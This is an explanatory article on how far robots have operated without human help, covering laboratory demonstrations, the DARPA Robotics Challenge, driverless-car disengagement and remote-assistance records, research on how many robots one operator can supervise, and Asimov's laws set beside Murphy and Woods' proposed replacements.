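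Manufacturers shipped nearly 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, and 69% of them went to research and education, shows and exhibitions, or government data-collection centres rather than to chores or factory work, according to figures from the market-research firm IDC in Exame's *A China criou um robô de 4 metros que levanta meia tonelada* (2026). Demonstrations can also be misleading. When Tesla showed its Optimus robot catching a tennis ball in 2024, an off-screen technician was guiding it, according to Scientific American's *Meet Your Future Robot Servants, Caregivers and Explorers*.

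## Tests of what robots could do unaided: laboratories, the DARPA Robotics Challenge and driverless cars

Laboratory demonstrations, a US government competition and road trials of driverless cars are better evidence than service records of what a robot could do without an operator.

### Folding towels and opening doors

In 2010 a robot at the University of California, Berkeley, folded towels without an operator. It was a PR2, a two-armed research robot on wheels made by the Californian company Willow Garage. Maitin-Shepard, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues described the work in *Cloth Grasp Point Detection Based on Multiple-View Geometric Cues* (2010). The robot picked up a crumpled towel from a table and turned it in front of two cameras to find a corner. It gripped that corner, found a second, pulled the towel straight, folded it on the table and put it on a stack.

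The robot succeeded in all 50 trials with single towels, which it had not encountered before. If it had failed with probability *p* each time, its chance of 50 successes in a row would have been (1 − *p*)^50, which is below 5% when *p* is more than about 5.8%. The trials are therefore good evidence that it failed less than about once in 17 attempts, at least with towels on that table.

The robot took an average of 1,478 seconds, or nearly 25 minutes, to fold each towel, according to a reader's comment under Boing Boing's *Robot folds laundry* (2010) that cites the team's paper. It spent much of this time finding corners. For each view of the towel, the software matched every pixel in one camera's picture to a pixel in the other's to work out the towel's three-dimensional shape. Pieter Abbeel, who led the laboratory, says in *Laundry duty getting you down?* (2011) that this took two or three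 seconds per pair of pictures. The robot needed so many views that it might take five minutes to find one corner. At that rate, finding the two corners would take about ten of the 25 minutes.

Abbeel's team then tried a method that needed much less vision. They gave the robot a model of how cloth hangs and a long list of hypotheses about which garment it was holding and where it was gripping it. The robot held the cloth up, measured its lowest point or its outline, and discarded the hypotheses that did not fit. It then changed its grip and repeated the process until one hypothesis remained. This reduced the computation, but people still had to supply the garment models.

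Doors and electrical sockets were difficult for other reasons. *Autonomous Door Opening and Plugging In with a Personal Robot* (Meeussen, Wise and colleagues, 2010) described a PR2 that drove around an office, opened doors and recharged itself from ordinary wall sockets. It used a laser scanner and cameras to find the door and its handle. Its estimate of the handle's position was never perfect, so the arm yielded slightly when it met resistance instead of forcing itself along the planned path.

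A plug has to line up with its socket to within a few millimetres, and small errors in the robot's estimate of its hand's position could prevent this. The PR2 used the same camera to locate both the plug and the socket, then reduced the gap between them, so an error that affected both measurements equally cancelled out.

A robot that succeeded in one building could still fail in another. In a later test, a PR2 tried to open 29 different doors, drawers and similar objects in five kitchens, and the whole system worked 51.9% of the time.

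These demonstrations came before deep learning was widely used in robotics. Engineers had to decide which features of an image mattered, such as the sharp bend at a towel's corner, and write a separate procedure for each task, so a program written to fold towels could not open a door. Goodrich and colleagues listed recognising objects, understanding scenes, planning and understanding language among the persistent problems, and called teleoperation of humanoid robots "a technological necessity at this time".

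Learning from examples later made folding much faster. *SpeedFolding* (2022) describes a two-armed robot that learned from 4,300 actions, some labelled by people and others through the robot's own trials. It folded crumpled garments in under two minutes on average, with a success rate of 93%. Its speed was 30 to 40 folds an hour, compared with three to six for earlier systems, according to the paper. The Berkeley robot's average works out at only 2.4. Its perfect score doesn't show that it was more reliable, because it folded towels, which are simple rectangles, while the newer robot had to fold clothes.

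In late 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence reported that its model π\*0.6 could fold laundry in real homes, assemble boxes and make espresso. The model learned from demonstrations, its own attempts and corrections by human operators. By the company's own measurements, this training more than doubled the work done per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate.

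### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

The DARPA Robotics Challenge, held after the Fukushima accident, tested robots on a course their builders did not control. At the Trials in Florida in December 2013, the tasks were driving a vehicle, crossing rough ground, climbing a ladder, clearing debris, opening doors, cutting through a wall, closing valves and attaching a hose. At the Finals in California in June 2015, the robots had to drive a vehicle, get out of it, open a door, turn a valve, cut a hole in a wall, do a surprise task, cross rubble and climb stairs. On one day, the surprise task was to move an electrical plug from one socket to another.

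DARPA lent some teams a humanoid robot called Atlas, made by the American company Boston Dynamics, while others built their own. The Finals were much harder than the Trials, but Robohub, a robotics news site, reported that the results were better.

| | Trials, 2013 | Finals, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams competing | 16 | 23 |
| Time allowed | 30 minutes for each task | One hour for all eight tasks |
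| Power | Through a cable | On board |
| Teams that scored any points | 13 | 19 |
| Teams that scored more than half the points | 3 | 10 |

The Japanese team SCHAFT won the Trials with 27 points out of 32, but withdrew from the competition after Google bought it. The Korean team KAIST won the Finals by completing all eight tasks in 44 minutes, according to Robohub's *DARPA Robotics Challenge leaves brilliant PR legacy* (2015). Two American teams also scored all eight points, IHMC in about 50 minutes and Carnegie Mellon University's Tartan Rescue in about 55. Crowe's *Why So Many Robots Struggled with the DARPA Challenge* (2015) reported that the other 20 teams did not finish.

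DARPA deliberately made it hard to control the robots remotely. Operators sat out of sight of the course, and at the Trials DARPA degraded their connection at regular intervals. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the connection during the bad periods carried 100 kilobits a second with a delay of 500 milliseconds. Gill Pratt, who ran the competition, told the magazine that the better robots had made substantial progress even then.

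At the Finals, a permanent link carried only 9,600 bits a second, so a compressed photograph of 50 kilobytes would have taken about 42 seconds to send. A much faster link carried pictures and laser scans from the robot, but indoors it cut out for up to 30 seconds at a time. An operator who tried to walk the robot by joystick might therefore have been acting on a picture half a minute old.

### How operators and software divided the work

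The teams responded by sending short commands and letting software on the robot work out the movements. In *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues found that the teams had divided the work in surprisingly similar ways, especially the leading teams with Atlas robots.

When a robot had to turn a valve, an operator typically marked the valve in a picture or a laser scan. On many teams, software then refined the marked position and measured the valve's size. The robot usually had a single stored plan for turning a valve, which it adjusted to these measurements. If everything went well, the operator often had to do nothing more than locate the valve. When the robot walked, software planned the footsteps and kept it balanced, and the operator could move a footstep that looked wrong.

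Things often went wrong, so operators wanted several ways to intervene. They might choose a whole task, change a setting such as speed, mark where the robot's hand or foot should go, move a hand in a given direction, or adjust a single joint. Several teams, including MIT's, had an operator inspect a planned movement on screen before the robot carried it out.

Some teams relied more on direct control. An operator on the German team NimbRo wore a virtual-reality headset and moved the robot's arms with handheld controllers. The team scored seven points in 34 minutes, faster than any other team that reached seven, although its robot, which had wheels at the ends of its legs, did not attempt the stairs. TRACLabs, an American team that aimed to keep its operator in the loop as much as possible, came ninth. The rankings therefore don't show that more autonomy gave teams a simple advantage, and differences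 between the robots' bodies make the teams harder to compare.

According to Atkeson and colleagues, no robot was fully teleoperated or fully autonomous, even within a single task. They thought the most anyone could reasonably have expected was a robot that could obey an instruction such as "turn valve 204" by consulting a map and choosing a suitable method, but none could. Teams knew the type of door handle, the vehicle and the valves in advance, and most had written software only for those objects.

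### Falls and operator errors

The Finals became famous for videos of robots falling over. No two-legged robot that fell got up on its own, and a few hit the ground so hard that they could not continue. IEEE Spectrum's *DARPA Robotics Challenge* shows one Japanese team taking its robot away on a stretcher.

Atkeson and colleagues found that operators on all of the top six teams in the DARPA Robotics Challenge made serious errors, each causing a fall, a long delay or a failed task. They argued that operators were responsible for the robots' good performance as well as many of the failures, and that better interfaces were therefore the most cost-effective way to improve the robots. Operators needed months of practice to control a robot and still made mistakes when they tried to hurry.

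Software and hardware failed too. Three strong teams had bugs that extensive testing on replica courses had not revealed. One Japanese robot misjudged the height of the ground by 4 cm and fell as it came off the rough terrain. KAIST had trouble because the drill bit at the competition was slightly longer than the one it had practised with. Atkeson's team found that its Atlas broke down every few hours or, at best, every few days, although Pratt had praised the leading teams' hardware after the Trials.

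Atkeson's team, WPI-CMU, based its account on reports that other teams volunteered and on videos of the event. The reports explain individual failures well, but they are poor evidence for error rates because teams chose what to disclose. WPI-CMU also had a stake in the conclusions. It wrote that, of the teams that attempted every task, only WPI-CMU itself and Tartan Rescue would have been useful, or perhaps even survived, in a disaster where nobody could go in to rescue the robot.

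WPI-CMU scored 14 of a possible 16 points over the two days without a fall or a human rescue, as ASME's *5 Lessons from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* reports. It used software that detected when the robot was about to lose its balance. A simple version of the calculation finds the robot's capture point, the place on the ground where it would have to put its weight to come to rest:

*c* = *x* + *v*√(*h*/*g*)

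Here *x* is the position of the robot's centre of mass, *v* its speed, *h* its height and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. With *h* at 1 metre and *v* at 25 cm a second, the capture point is about 8 cm ahead of the centre of mass. If the edge of the foot is only 5 cm ahead, the robot is about to tip over, although its centre of mass is still above its foot. The team's version also allowed for outside forces, such as the push from a wall that the robot was drilling.

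*NO FALLS, NO RESETS*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, describes how the robot stopped what it was doing when its capture point moved too far, which gave a remote supervisor time to intervene. During one drilling task the robot nearly pushed itself over, froze, and stayed upright while an operator worked out how to recover and moved it back to safety. The software had detected the danger sooner than a person could have over a poor link.

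Researchers who watched the operators reached related conclusions. Yanco, Norton and colleagues (2015), in *Analysis of Human-Robot Interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials*, studied eight teams and associated better performance with more automation, fewer operators and more sensor fusion (combining data from several sensors in one view). After the Finals, Norton, Ober and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals*, put more weight on matching the operator's work to the robot's abilities. Boston Engineering (2022), in a later summary of both studies, added training, technique and simulating a movement before carrying it out.

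These are correlations among a small number of teams. A team with more money might have had a better interface, a better robot and more time to practise, so the studies can't separate the effect of each.

The poor link forced teams to automate balance and movement, but they still relied on it in ways they could have avoided. On the second day, WPI-CMU lost contact for at least six minutes in an area where DARPA had promised full communications, and its robot stood waiting in front of the stairs. Tartan Rescue lost contact while its robot was driving, and the robot crashed the car. Atkeson and colleagues thought both teams could easily have programmed better behavior. Tartan Rescue's robot could have stopped, or even driven the whole course by itself.

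Robots have become much better at walking since then, although people often stay close by. In April 2025, 21 humanoid robots entered a half-marathon in Beijing with human handlers, and six finished. The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took about 2 hours 40 minutes, needed three battery changes and fell once. The robots of 2015 could not have run that far, but the race did not require a robot to open a door or find a valve.

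### Google's cars and their safety drivers

DARPA held three competitions for driverless vehicles between 2004 and 2007, and Google hired some of the leading competitors to start its own project in 2009. Sebastian Thrun announced the project in *What we're driving at* (2010), a post on the company's blog. By then the cars had covered more than 140,000 miles.

A trained safety driver always sat behind the wheel of Google's cars, ready to take over, and a second employee in the passenger seat monitored the software. Before a test, someone drove an ordinary car along the route to map the lanes and road conditions. The driverless car compared this map with what its laser scanner, radar and cameras detected, which made it easier to pick out anything that moved.

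By August 2012 the cars had driven more than 300,000 miles, and Chris Urmson, another leader of the project, wrote in *The self-driving car logs more miles on new wheels* (2012) that none had had an accident under computer control. He also acknowledged that the cars still had to master snow-covered roads and temporary signs at roadworks. The cars achieved this record with safety drivers, so we can't tell from it how many accidents there would have been without the drivers.

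Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars in June 2011. It required the state's motor vehicle department to write detailed rules, which took effect the following March. During a test, two people had to be in the car, one of them in the driver's seat and able to take control.

Google received the first Nevada test licence in May 2012, after state officials rode in one of its cars to test it. Mark Harris obtained the records of that test for IEEE Spectrum's *How Google's Autonomous Car Passed the First U.S. State Self-Driving Test* (2014). The records show that Google chose the route and limited the roads and weather the car would face. Google's staff took control twice, once after the car came to roadworks.

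California's law, which followed in September 2012, required a test driver to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the car and be able to take over immediately. It defined the operator as the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody is there, the person who switches on the driving system. This definition allowed for future cars without a driver, which would still have a legal operator.

The law also affected the cars' design. In 2014 Google unveiled a small car designed to have no steering wheel or pedals. Google had to fit temporary ones before testing the car on California's roads, so that a test driver could take over.

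### The first disengagement reports

California's testing rules, which took effect in September 2014, required companies to report disengagements. The state counted a disengagement when the driving system failed and switched off, or when safety required the test driver to take over immediately. The first reports covered the period up to November 2015.

Google reported 341 disengagements in 424,331 miles, or about one every 1,244 miles. The table gives the equivalent rate for some of the other companies.

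| Company | Miles driven autonomously | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 |
| Volkswagen | 14,945 | 260 | 57 |
| Delphi | 16,662 | 405 | 41 |
| Nissan | 1,485 | 106 | 14 |
| Bosch | 935 | 625 | 1.5 |

Most disengagements would not have led to an accident, so the reports don't show that Google's cars were more than 20 times as safe as Volkswagen's. In 272 of Google's cases, the system detected a fault and handed over control, and in the other 69 the driver took over for safety. Google replayed these 69 in simulation and concluded that the car would have hit something in 13 of them, or about once every 33,000 miles. This figure is an estimate, because Google's engineers had to assume what the car and everyone around it would have done next.

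Companies also differed in which disengagements they reported. Google said its drivers had taken over many thousands of times in situations it did not consider reportable, such as when they wanted to end a test. Another company might have included some of these. Tesla reported no disengagements, which would put it first in any ranking by that measure, but its report gave no evidence that it had done much autonomous driving on California's roads.

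The number also depends on how cautious the driver is. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble will report more disengagements and may have fewer accidents. If companies expect to be judged by the number, they have a reason to tell drivers to wait longer before taking over.

Disengagement rates also depend on where the cars are driven. Suppose company A's cars go 10,000 miles between disengagements on motorways and 100 in cities, and do 90% of their driving on motorways. Company B's cars go twice as far between disengagements on both kinds of road, but do 90% of their driving in cities. Company A averages 917 miles per disengagement overall and company B only 222, so B looks about four times worse even though its system is better on both kinds of road.

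Disengagement rates are also uncertain when they are based on few events. In 2019 the Chinese company Baidu reported six disengagements in 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo, formerly Google's project, reported one every 13,219 miles over 1.45 million miles. With only six events, Baidu's underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from one every 8,300 miles or so to one every 49,000. The figures therefore couldn't show which company had the better system, even if both had driven on the same roads and followed the same reporting policy.

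Measuring safety requires counts of crashes and injuries over enough miles for those counts to be reliable. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than American drivers' rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. The reasoning is the same as for the 50 towels, and the required distance is −ln(0.05) divided by the death rate, or about 275 million miles. Google's first report covered about 0.15% of that distance.

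The figures are more useful for tracking one company over time, if its roads and reporting policy stay roughly the same. Google's system had one detected failure every 785 miles in late 2014 and one every 5,318 miles about a year later. This is reasonable evidence that the software had improved, but not that it could drive safely without a human driver.

### Robotaxis and their remote staff

California changed its rules in 2018 to allow tests without anyone in the car, as long as the company kept a communication link to a remote operator. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in 2020 and later expanded to San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities. Its cars drive only in areas the company has chosen and are at level 4 on the SAE scale.

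A much better test of safety is now possible. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who included Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver with estimates for human drivers in the same cities, and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. Waymo's involvement is a reason for caution, but the study counts injuries instead of disengagements, and no safety driver was in the car to prevent crashes.

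Waymo's cars still contact remote staff when they cannot interpret a situation. A car might send a query about whether a road is closed, and a remote worker looks through its cameras and answers or suggests a route. Waymo says the car keeps control of the driving and can reject the suggestion. This is a form of supervisory control, although the car starts many of the exchanges.

Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a February 2026 letter that about 70 of these workers were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is about one worker for every 43 cars, or for somewhat fewer cars if many were parked. The figure leaves out the people who clean, charge and retrieve the cars.

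Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, said in November 2023 that its cars requested remote assistance every four to five miles and received it for 2–4% of their time on the road. It had about one remote worker for every 15 to 20 cars, so each worker would have been busy 30–80% of the time if the requests came evenly. Cruise added that its cars often requested help before it was certain that they needed it.

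A year earlier Cruise had reported nine disengagements in about 863,000 miles of testing with safety drivers, or one every 96,000 miles. The two figures cover different periods and different kinds of event, but they suggest that the disengagement rate is a poor measure of how much a car depends on people, because a request for advice does not count as a disengagement if the car stays in autonomous mode. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

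Other companies have kept someone in the car for longer. When Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, an employee monitored each trip from the front passenger seat and could stop the car. Like safety drivers, these monitors can lose concentration.

Remote staff can help many cars as long as the cars do not all need help at once. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm what to do, and so many requests arrived at the same time that the answers were delayed. Some cars stopped in the road while they waited, adding to the congestion, and Waymo suspended its service in the city.

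## Experiments on how many robots one person can supervise

Cruise had about one remote worker for every 15 to 20 of its driverless cars. Some twenty years earlier, researchers at Brigham Young University had started working out how to predict such ratios, mostly with simulated robots and student volunteers.

### The fan-out formula

The prediction combines two times. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a robot can be left alone before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time (*IT*) is how long the operator then needs to make its performance acceptable again. Both are averages, because a robot might run into trouble after ten seconds one time and five minutes another.

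Suppose that each robot can be left for 120 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. After helping the first robot, the operator has 120 seconds free, which is enough to help four more. By then the first robot needs help again, so the operator can run five robots at most. In general, the operator can look after one robot plus *NT*/*IT* others:

fan-out = *NT*/*IT* + 1 = (*NT* + *IT*)/*IT*

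Olsen and Goodrich reach the same result in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* using robot attention demand, the share of the operator's time that one robot takes up. The fan-out is 1 divided by that share, which is 30/150, or 20%, in the example. A robot steered by joystick has a neglect time close to zero, so it takes up nearly all of the operator's time and the fan-out is about 1.

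Neglect time depends on the environment and the operator as well as the robot. It gets shorter if there are more obstacles, if the operator sets a higher standard for acceptable performance, or if the operator doesn't trust the robot and steps in early. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that a designer can lengthen it by slowing the robot down, since a slow robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. That would raise the fan-out, but the robots might not get any more done.

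### Waiting and switching

Five robots would keep this operator constantly busy only if they took turns needing help. *Cooperating Robots for Search and Rescue* (2006) distinguishes the average demand on an operator's attention from simultaneous demands, which cause bottlenecks. If the five robots needed help at random moments and for random lengths of time, a standard queueing model (with exponentially distributed times) gives an average wait of about 37 seconds per request, even though the operator would be idle for a fifth of the time.

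Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added this wait time (*WT*) to the formula:

fan-out = *NT*/(*IT* + *WT*) + 1

Wait time includes the time a robot spends in the queue and the time before the operator notices that it needs help. When operators switch to a robot, they also need time to remember what it was doing, which counts as interaction time. The table adds these delays one at a time to the earlier example, using made-up but plausible lengths.

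| Delay added | Calculation | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 120/30 + 1 | 5 |
| 10 seconds to switch between robots | 120/40 + 1 | 4 |
| 20 seconds in the queue | 120/60 + 1 | 3 |
| 60 seconds before the operator notices | 120/120 + 1 | 2 |

Cummings and Mitchell describe their formula as an upper limit, not a forecast. They cite studies in which people performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time. If each robot takes up 20% of the operator's time, a 70% limit allows three robots, even without counting any delays.

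### Measuring fan-out

In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested the idea by having people search simulated mazes. They first tried to measure neglect time by giving a robot a random goal and timing how long it made progress alone. These times were too long, because real users redirected robots that were heading for a dead end and gave short, safe commands to robots they did not trust. They therefore measured activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command. In their version of the formula, fan-out is activity time divided by interaction time.

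The first participants were paid students, some of whom did not try very hard. The researchers then held races with cash prizes for groups of eight. Each person had 18 robots, far more than they could use, and had to find ten targets. The researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots active during the race.

| Type of robot | Fan-out, 35% obstacles | Fan-out, 22% obstacles |
|---|---|---|
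| Stops at an obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off and keeps trying | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a way around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

All three types had the same controls, so the large differences in fan-out came from the robots' own abilities. The controls mattered too. A lower screen resolution, which made people scroll around the maze, reduced the fan-out of the planning robots from 5.1 to 4.0. Tripling the speed of the simplest robots had an even larger effect, reducing their fan-out from 2.5 to 0.9, which means that people couldn't keep even one robot moving all the time.

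The races are weaker evidence for the formula. The researchers could not measure interaction time directly, because operators spend much of it thinking, so they calculated it from activity time and fan-out. If the formula was right, the calculated time should have been about the same for every robot with the same controls. This held in the first two races, but not for the simplest robots on the low-resolution screen.

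Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, measured how fast a robot's performance declined when its operator ignored it. Forty students guided simulated robots through mazes, and the software regularly interrupted the students to have them do arithmetic or guide a second robot. Some used a joystick, some told the robot what to do at the next junction, and some gave it a series of waypoints. After 30 seconds of neglect, a robot with waypoints still worked at about 40% of its capacity, while the others had stopped or nearly stopped making progress.

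They repeated part of the experiment with a real robot in a condemned building, using eight students who had driven it before. Robots given waypoints still tolerated neglect better, but robots given instructions junction by junction now reached a higher peak performance. The real robot could not locate itself exactly, so a waypoint on the map sometimes corresponded to the wrong place in the building, a problem that had not appeared in the simulator.

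The researchers then used measurements from 13 people to predict how quickly another 24 would complete a task with three simulated robots. The predictions were close in simple mazes. In complex mazes with junction-by-junction control, people finished much sooner than predicted. They stationed robots in different parts of the maze and waited for a target to appear near one of them. The formula assumes that each robot has its own job, but here any robot could collect any target, so people could ignore a robot without losing much.

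### How waiting reduced the predictions

Cummings and Mitchell gave 12 people four simulated drones each and asked them to attack a series of air-defence targets. Nine were officers or trainees in the armed forces, and nine had flown aircraft, but none had operated a real drone. The drones flew themselves, and the participants changed the plans when something unexpected happened. Each person did one session with seven such changes and another with 13.

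The software had four versions, each used by three people. One listed the schedule as text and another drew it as a timeline. The third also warned of busy periods and recommended changes, and the fourth armed and fired the weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

In the busier sessions, including waiting time lowered the predicted number of drones one person could supervise by 36% with software that fired automatically, and by as much as 67% with other software. Most of the waiting happened because people had not noticed a problem, such as a drone circling over a target it should already have attacked. Such lapses made up 63% of all waiting in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones.

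Operators did worst with the software that recommended changes to the schedule. They became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones, and long queues built up. More help from the computer therefore did not always free up the operator's attention.

With only three people per version, one unusual participant could have changed the results considerably. The software recorded a lapse whenever a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing, so some lapses may have been time the operator spent thinking, rather than a failure to notice. Everyone had four drones, so the 36% and 67% are changes in a prediction, and the experiment didn't test whether people would have done better with two drones or worse with six.

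In *How Search and Its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, Wang, Lewis and colleagues (2009) had participants control teams of 4, 8 or 12 robots in a realistic simulation of urban search and rescue. One group planned the robots' paths and searched for victims with their cameras. A second group only explored, and a third only searched with the cameras while the robots followed paths set in advance.

People who did both jobs performed better with eight robots than with four, but worse with 12 than with eight. Their workload rose each time robots were added, and each robot contributed less. The researchers concluded that one person could directly control somewhere between eight and 12 robots. Since the experiment tested only three team sizes, the best number could have been anywhere between five and 11.

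### When the operator only watches

According to the formula, fan-out rises when robots can be left alone for longer. But an operator who rarely has to do anything may be less able to help when something goes wrong.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about the people who run industrial plants. She argued that designers automate because they consider operators unreliable, but then leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Operators have to watch for faults, although people can't watch effectively for much more than half an hour when very little happens. They also have to take over in an emergency, although they have had little recent practice.

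Taking over also requires knowing what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shifts to get a feel for the plant, which nobody can do in an emergency. She also noted that the first operators of an automated plant could use skills they had learned by running it manually, but later operators would never have run it that way. The most successful automatic systems, which seldom need human intervention, might therefore require the most investment in training.

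Later experiments tested parts of her argument. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make decisions about a simulated car journey with five levels of computer help, ranging from none to a computer that decided everything. When the computer failed, people who had relied on full automation took longer to make decisions than those who had worked manually. The people who had relied on full automation had seen the relevant information but understood it less well. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because they had been receiving decisions passively instead of making them.

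In *Design of Automation for Telerobots* (2000), David Kaber, Emrah Onal and Endsley had participants use a simulated remote-controlled robot to handle hazardous materials, with five different divisions of work between person and computer. While the automation worked, more of it generally improved performance and reduced workload. When it failed and participants had to work manually, those who had been doing more of the work themselves tended to cope better. Similarly, people in Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment recovered less well if the computer had been carrying out the actions.

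*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, supports this trade-off. More automation was associated with better routine performance and a lower workload, but also with poorer awareness of the situation and poorer performance after a failure. The harm was greatest when the automation chose what to do as well as analysing information.

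Most of this evidence comes from laboratory tasks that participants had only just learned. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports finding no such trade-off among licensed nuclear power plant operators in a realistic simulator. Years of training may protect professionals, or the effect may have been too small for the study to detect. Either way, the laboratory results are a poor guide to how badly an experienced operator would perform.

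Fan-out rises less than expected if longer neglect makes it harder for the operator to take over. Suppose engineers improve the robots in the first example so that they can be left for 600 seconds instead of 120. If each interaction still took 30 seconds, one person could run 21 robots. But if the operator needed 120 seconds to work out what had happened and fix it, the fan-out would be only six, compared with the original five.

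### From simulators to robots in service

Real robots often needed more people than the experiments suggest. *Predicting operator capacity for supervisory control of multiple UAVs* notes that military drones often had several operators each, and that researchers hoped to have one operator control several drones instead. Each tethered robot at the World Trade Center needed two people. The standard formula cannot represent these cases because it always gives at least one robot per operator. It also treats the operator's work as a single job, although steering a robot, handling its tether and studying its video may each need someone's full attention.

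Simulators leave out much of what goes wrong with real robots. Olsen and Wood acknowledge that their simulated robots never crashed or broke down, so people trusted them more than they would have trusted real ones. When all the robots started in one corner, they got in each other's way, so Olsen and Wood spread them around the edge of the maze. This helped the researchers study the controls, but a rescue team usually has to send its robots in through whatever entrance it can find.

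Some of the differences could instead make the fan-out estimate too low. Students, for example, may need longer than trained operators to solve a problem. For this reason, Crandall and colleagues recommend measuring people with the same skills as the eventual users. Cummings and Mitchell sped up their simulation to fit a mission of several hours into 30 minutes. Their participants had less time to deal with each problem than a real crew would, but they also avoided the long, dull stretches in which a real crew might lose concentration.

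Driverless taxis allow a rough check on the formula. Cruise's cars received help for 2–4% of their time on the road, so the formula gives a ceiling of 25 to 50 cars per remote worker, well above the company's actual ratio. The formula assumes the robots' problems are unrelated, which was not true of Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut.

In a field exercise in November 2021, one commander directed far more robots than one person had supervised in the early experiments. Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker describe the exercise in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023). It was part of a DARPA programme and used a swarm of drones and ground robots at a US Army training site. The commander wore sensors that were used to estimate workload. The estimates often crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions.

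The commander could assign a task, such as watching a building, to a whole group of robots, and software decided what each one should do. The interaction time was therefore spread over many robots, whereas the original formula is based on an operator helping them one at a time. The three researchers belonged to the team that built the system. The results cover too few commanders to show how most people would manage, and the ratio also doesn't count the people who set up the robots and changed their batteries.

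## Rules for the people who build and operate robots

The best-known rules for robots come from fiction. In a 1942 short story, Isaac Asimov gave his robots three laws. A robot must not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let a person come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the first law. It must protect itself unless that would break either of the first two.

Many of Asimov's plots are about robots that follow his three laws of robotics logically and still do the wrong thing. Journalists, philosophers and surgeons nevertheless used the laws as a starting point for discussing real robots. In 2009 Robin Murphy and David Woods argued that real robots could not follow Asimov's laws, and proposed three of their own.

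### Why robots could not follow Asimov's laws

To obey the first law, a robot has to know where people are and what might hurt them. Murphy and Woods pointed out that many robots said to recognise people were detecting heat or movement, which works only in limited settings. Commercial face-recognition products often disappointed even when the person stood still. Armed forces had also begun to arm robots, which made the law obsolete for those machines.

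The second law requires a robot to understand orders. By 2009 computers could recognize spoken words fairly consistently and handle well-structured tasks, but they could not follow an open-ended conversation. People also convey orders by pointing or through their tone of voice. A robot told to "get rid of that" has to work out what "that" is, and whether the speaker wants it moved or destroyed.

The third law, self-protection, should have been the easiest to follow, since robots were expensive and their owners wanted to keep them. Even the cheap Roomba could detect a staircase. But bomb-disposal robots left all safety to an operator who might be exhausted and watching a delayed picture. Murphy and Woods compared this to making an astronaut ask mission control for permission to duck. Guarded motion had existed since the 1960s, but it needed extra sensors, and they thought customers wouldn't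 pay for these because they were too confident that nothing would go wrong. Money was therefore the main reason robots didn't protect themselves, but not the main reason they failed to recognise people or understand orders.

Some of these objections are now out of date. Driverless taxis detect pedestrians well enough to carry passengers without a driver, and language models can interpret much looser instructions than the software of 2009 could. The objection about accountability has held up better because it does not depend on how good a robot's sensors are. After an accident, people look for whoever set the robot up wrongly or failed to stop it, and the law treats the robot as a product.

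Murphy and Woods described the difference with two terms from *Moral Machines*, a 2009 book by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. Functional morality is a machine's own capacity to assess and respond to moral considerations. Operational morality means that the people who design, deploy and operate a machine are morally responsible for its actions. A hospital robot delivering an urgent drug would show functional morality if it met a patient on crutches and weighed the patient's safety against the urgency of the delivery. If it slowed down because its designers had limited its speed near people, the morality would be operational. Asimov's laws assume functional morality and leave out the designers, owners and operators.

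### The replacement laws

| | Asimov | Murphy and Woods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A robot must not harm people or let them come to harm | People must not deploy a robot unless the robot and its human team meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics |
| 2 | A robot must obey people | A robot must respond to people in a way that suits their roles |
| 3 | A robot must protect itself | A robot must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly |

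The first replacement law applies to people. Murphy and Woods wanted robot developers to adopt practices from aviation and medicine, such as using checklists, safety officers and "black box" recorders. They thought some research groups preferred asking forgiveness to asking permission. Their example was a Carnegie Mellon University team that set out to drive across the United States autonomously in 1995 without all the necessary permits and was stopped in Kansas.

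The second law replaces the duty to obey people with a duty to respond to them appropriately. A robot might ignore a hacker, or ask someone who exceeds their authority to have a superior confirm the order. In a hospital corridor, it might be expected to acknowledge the people it passes as well as avoid hitting them.

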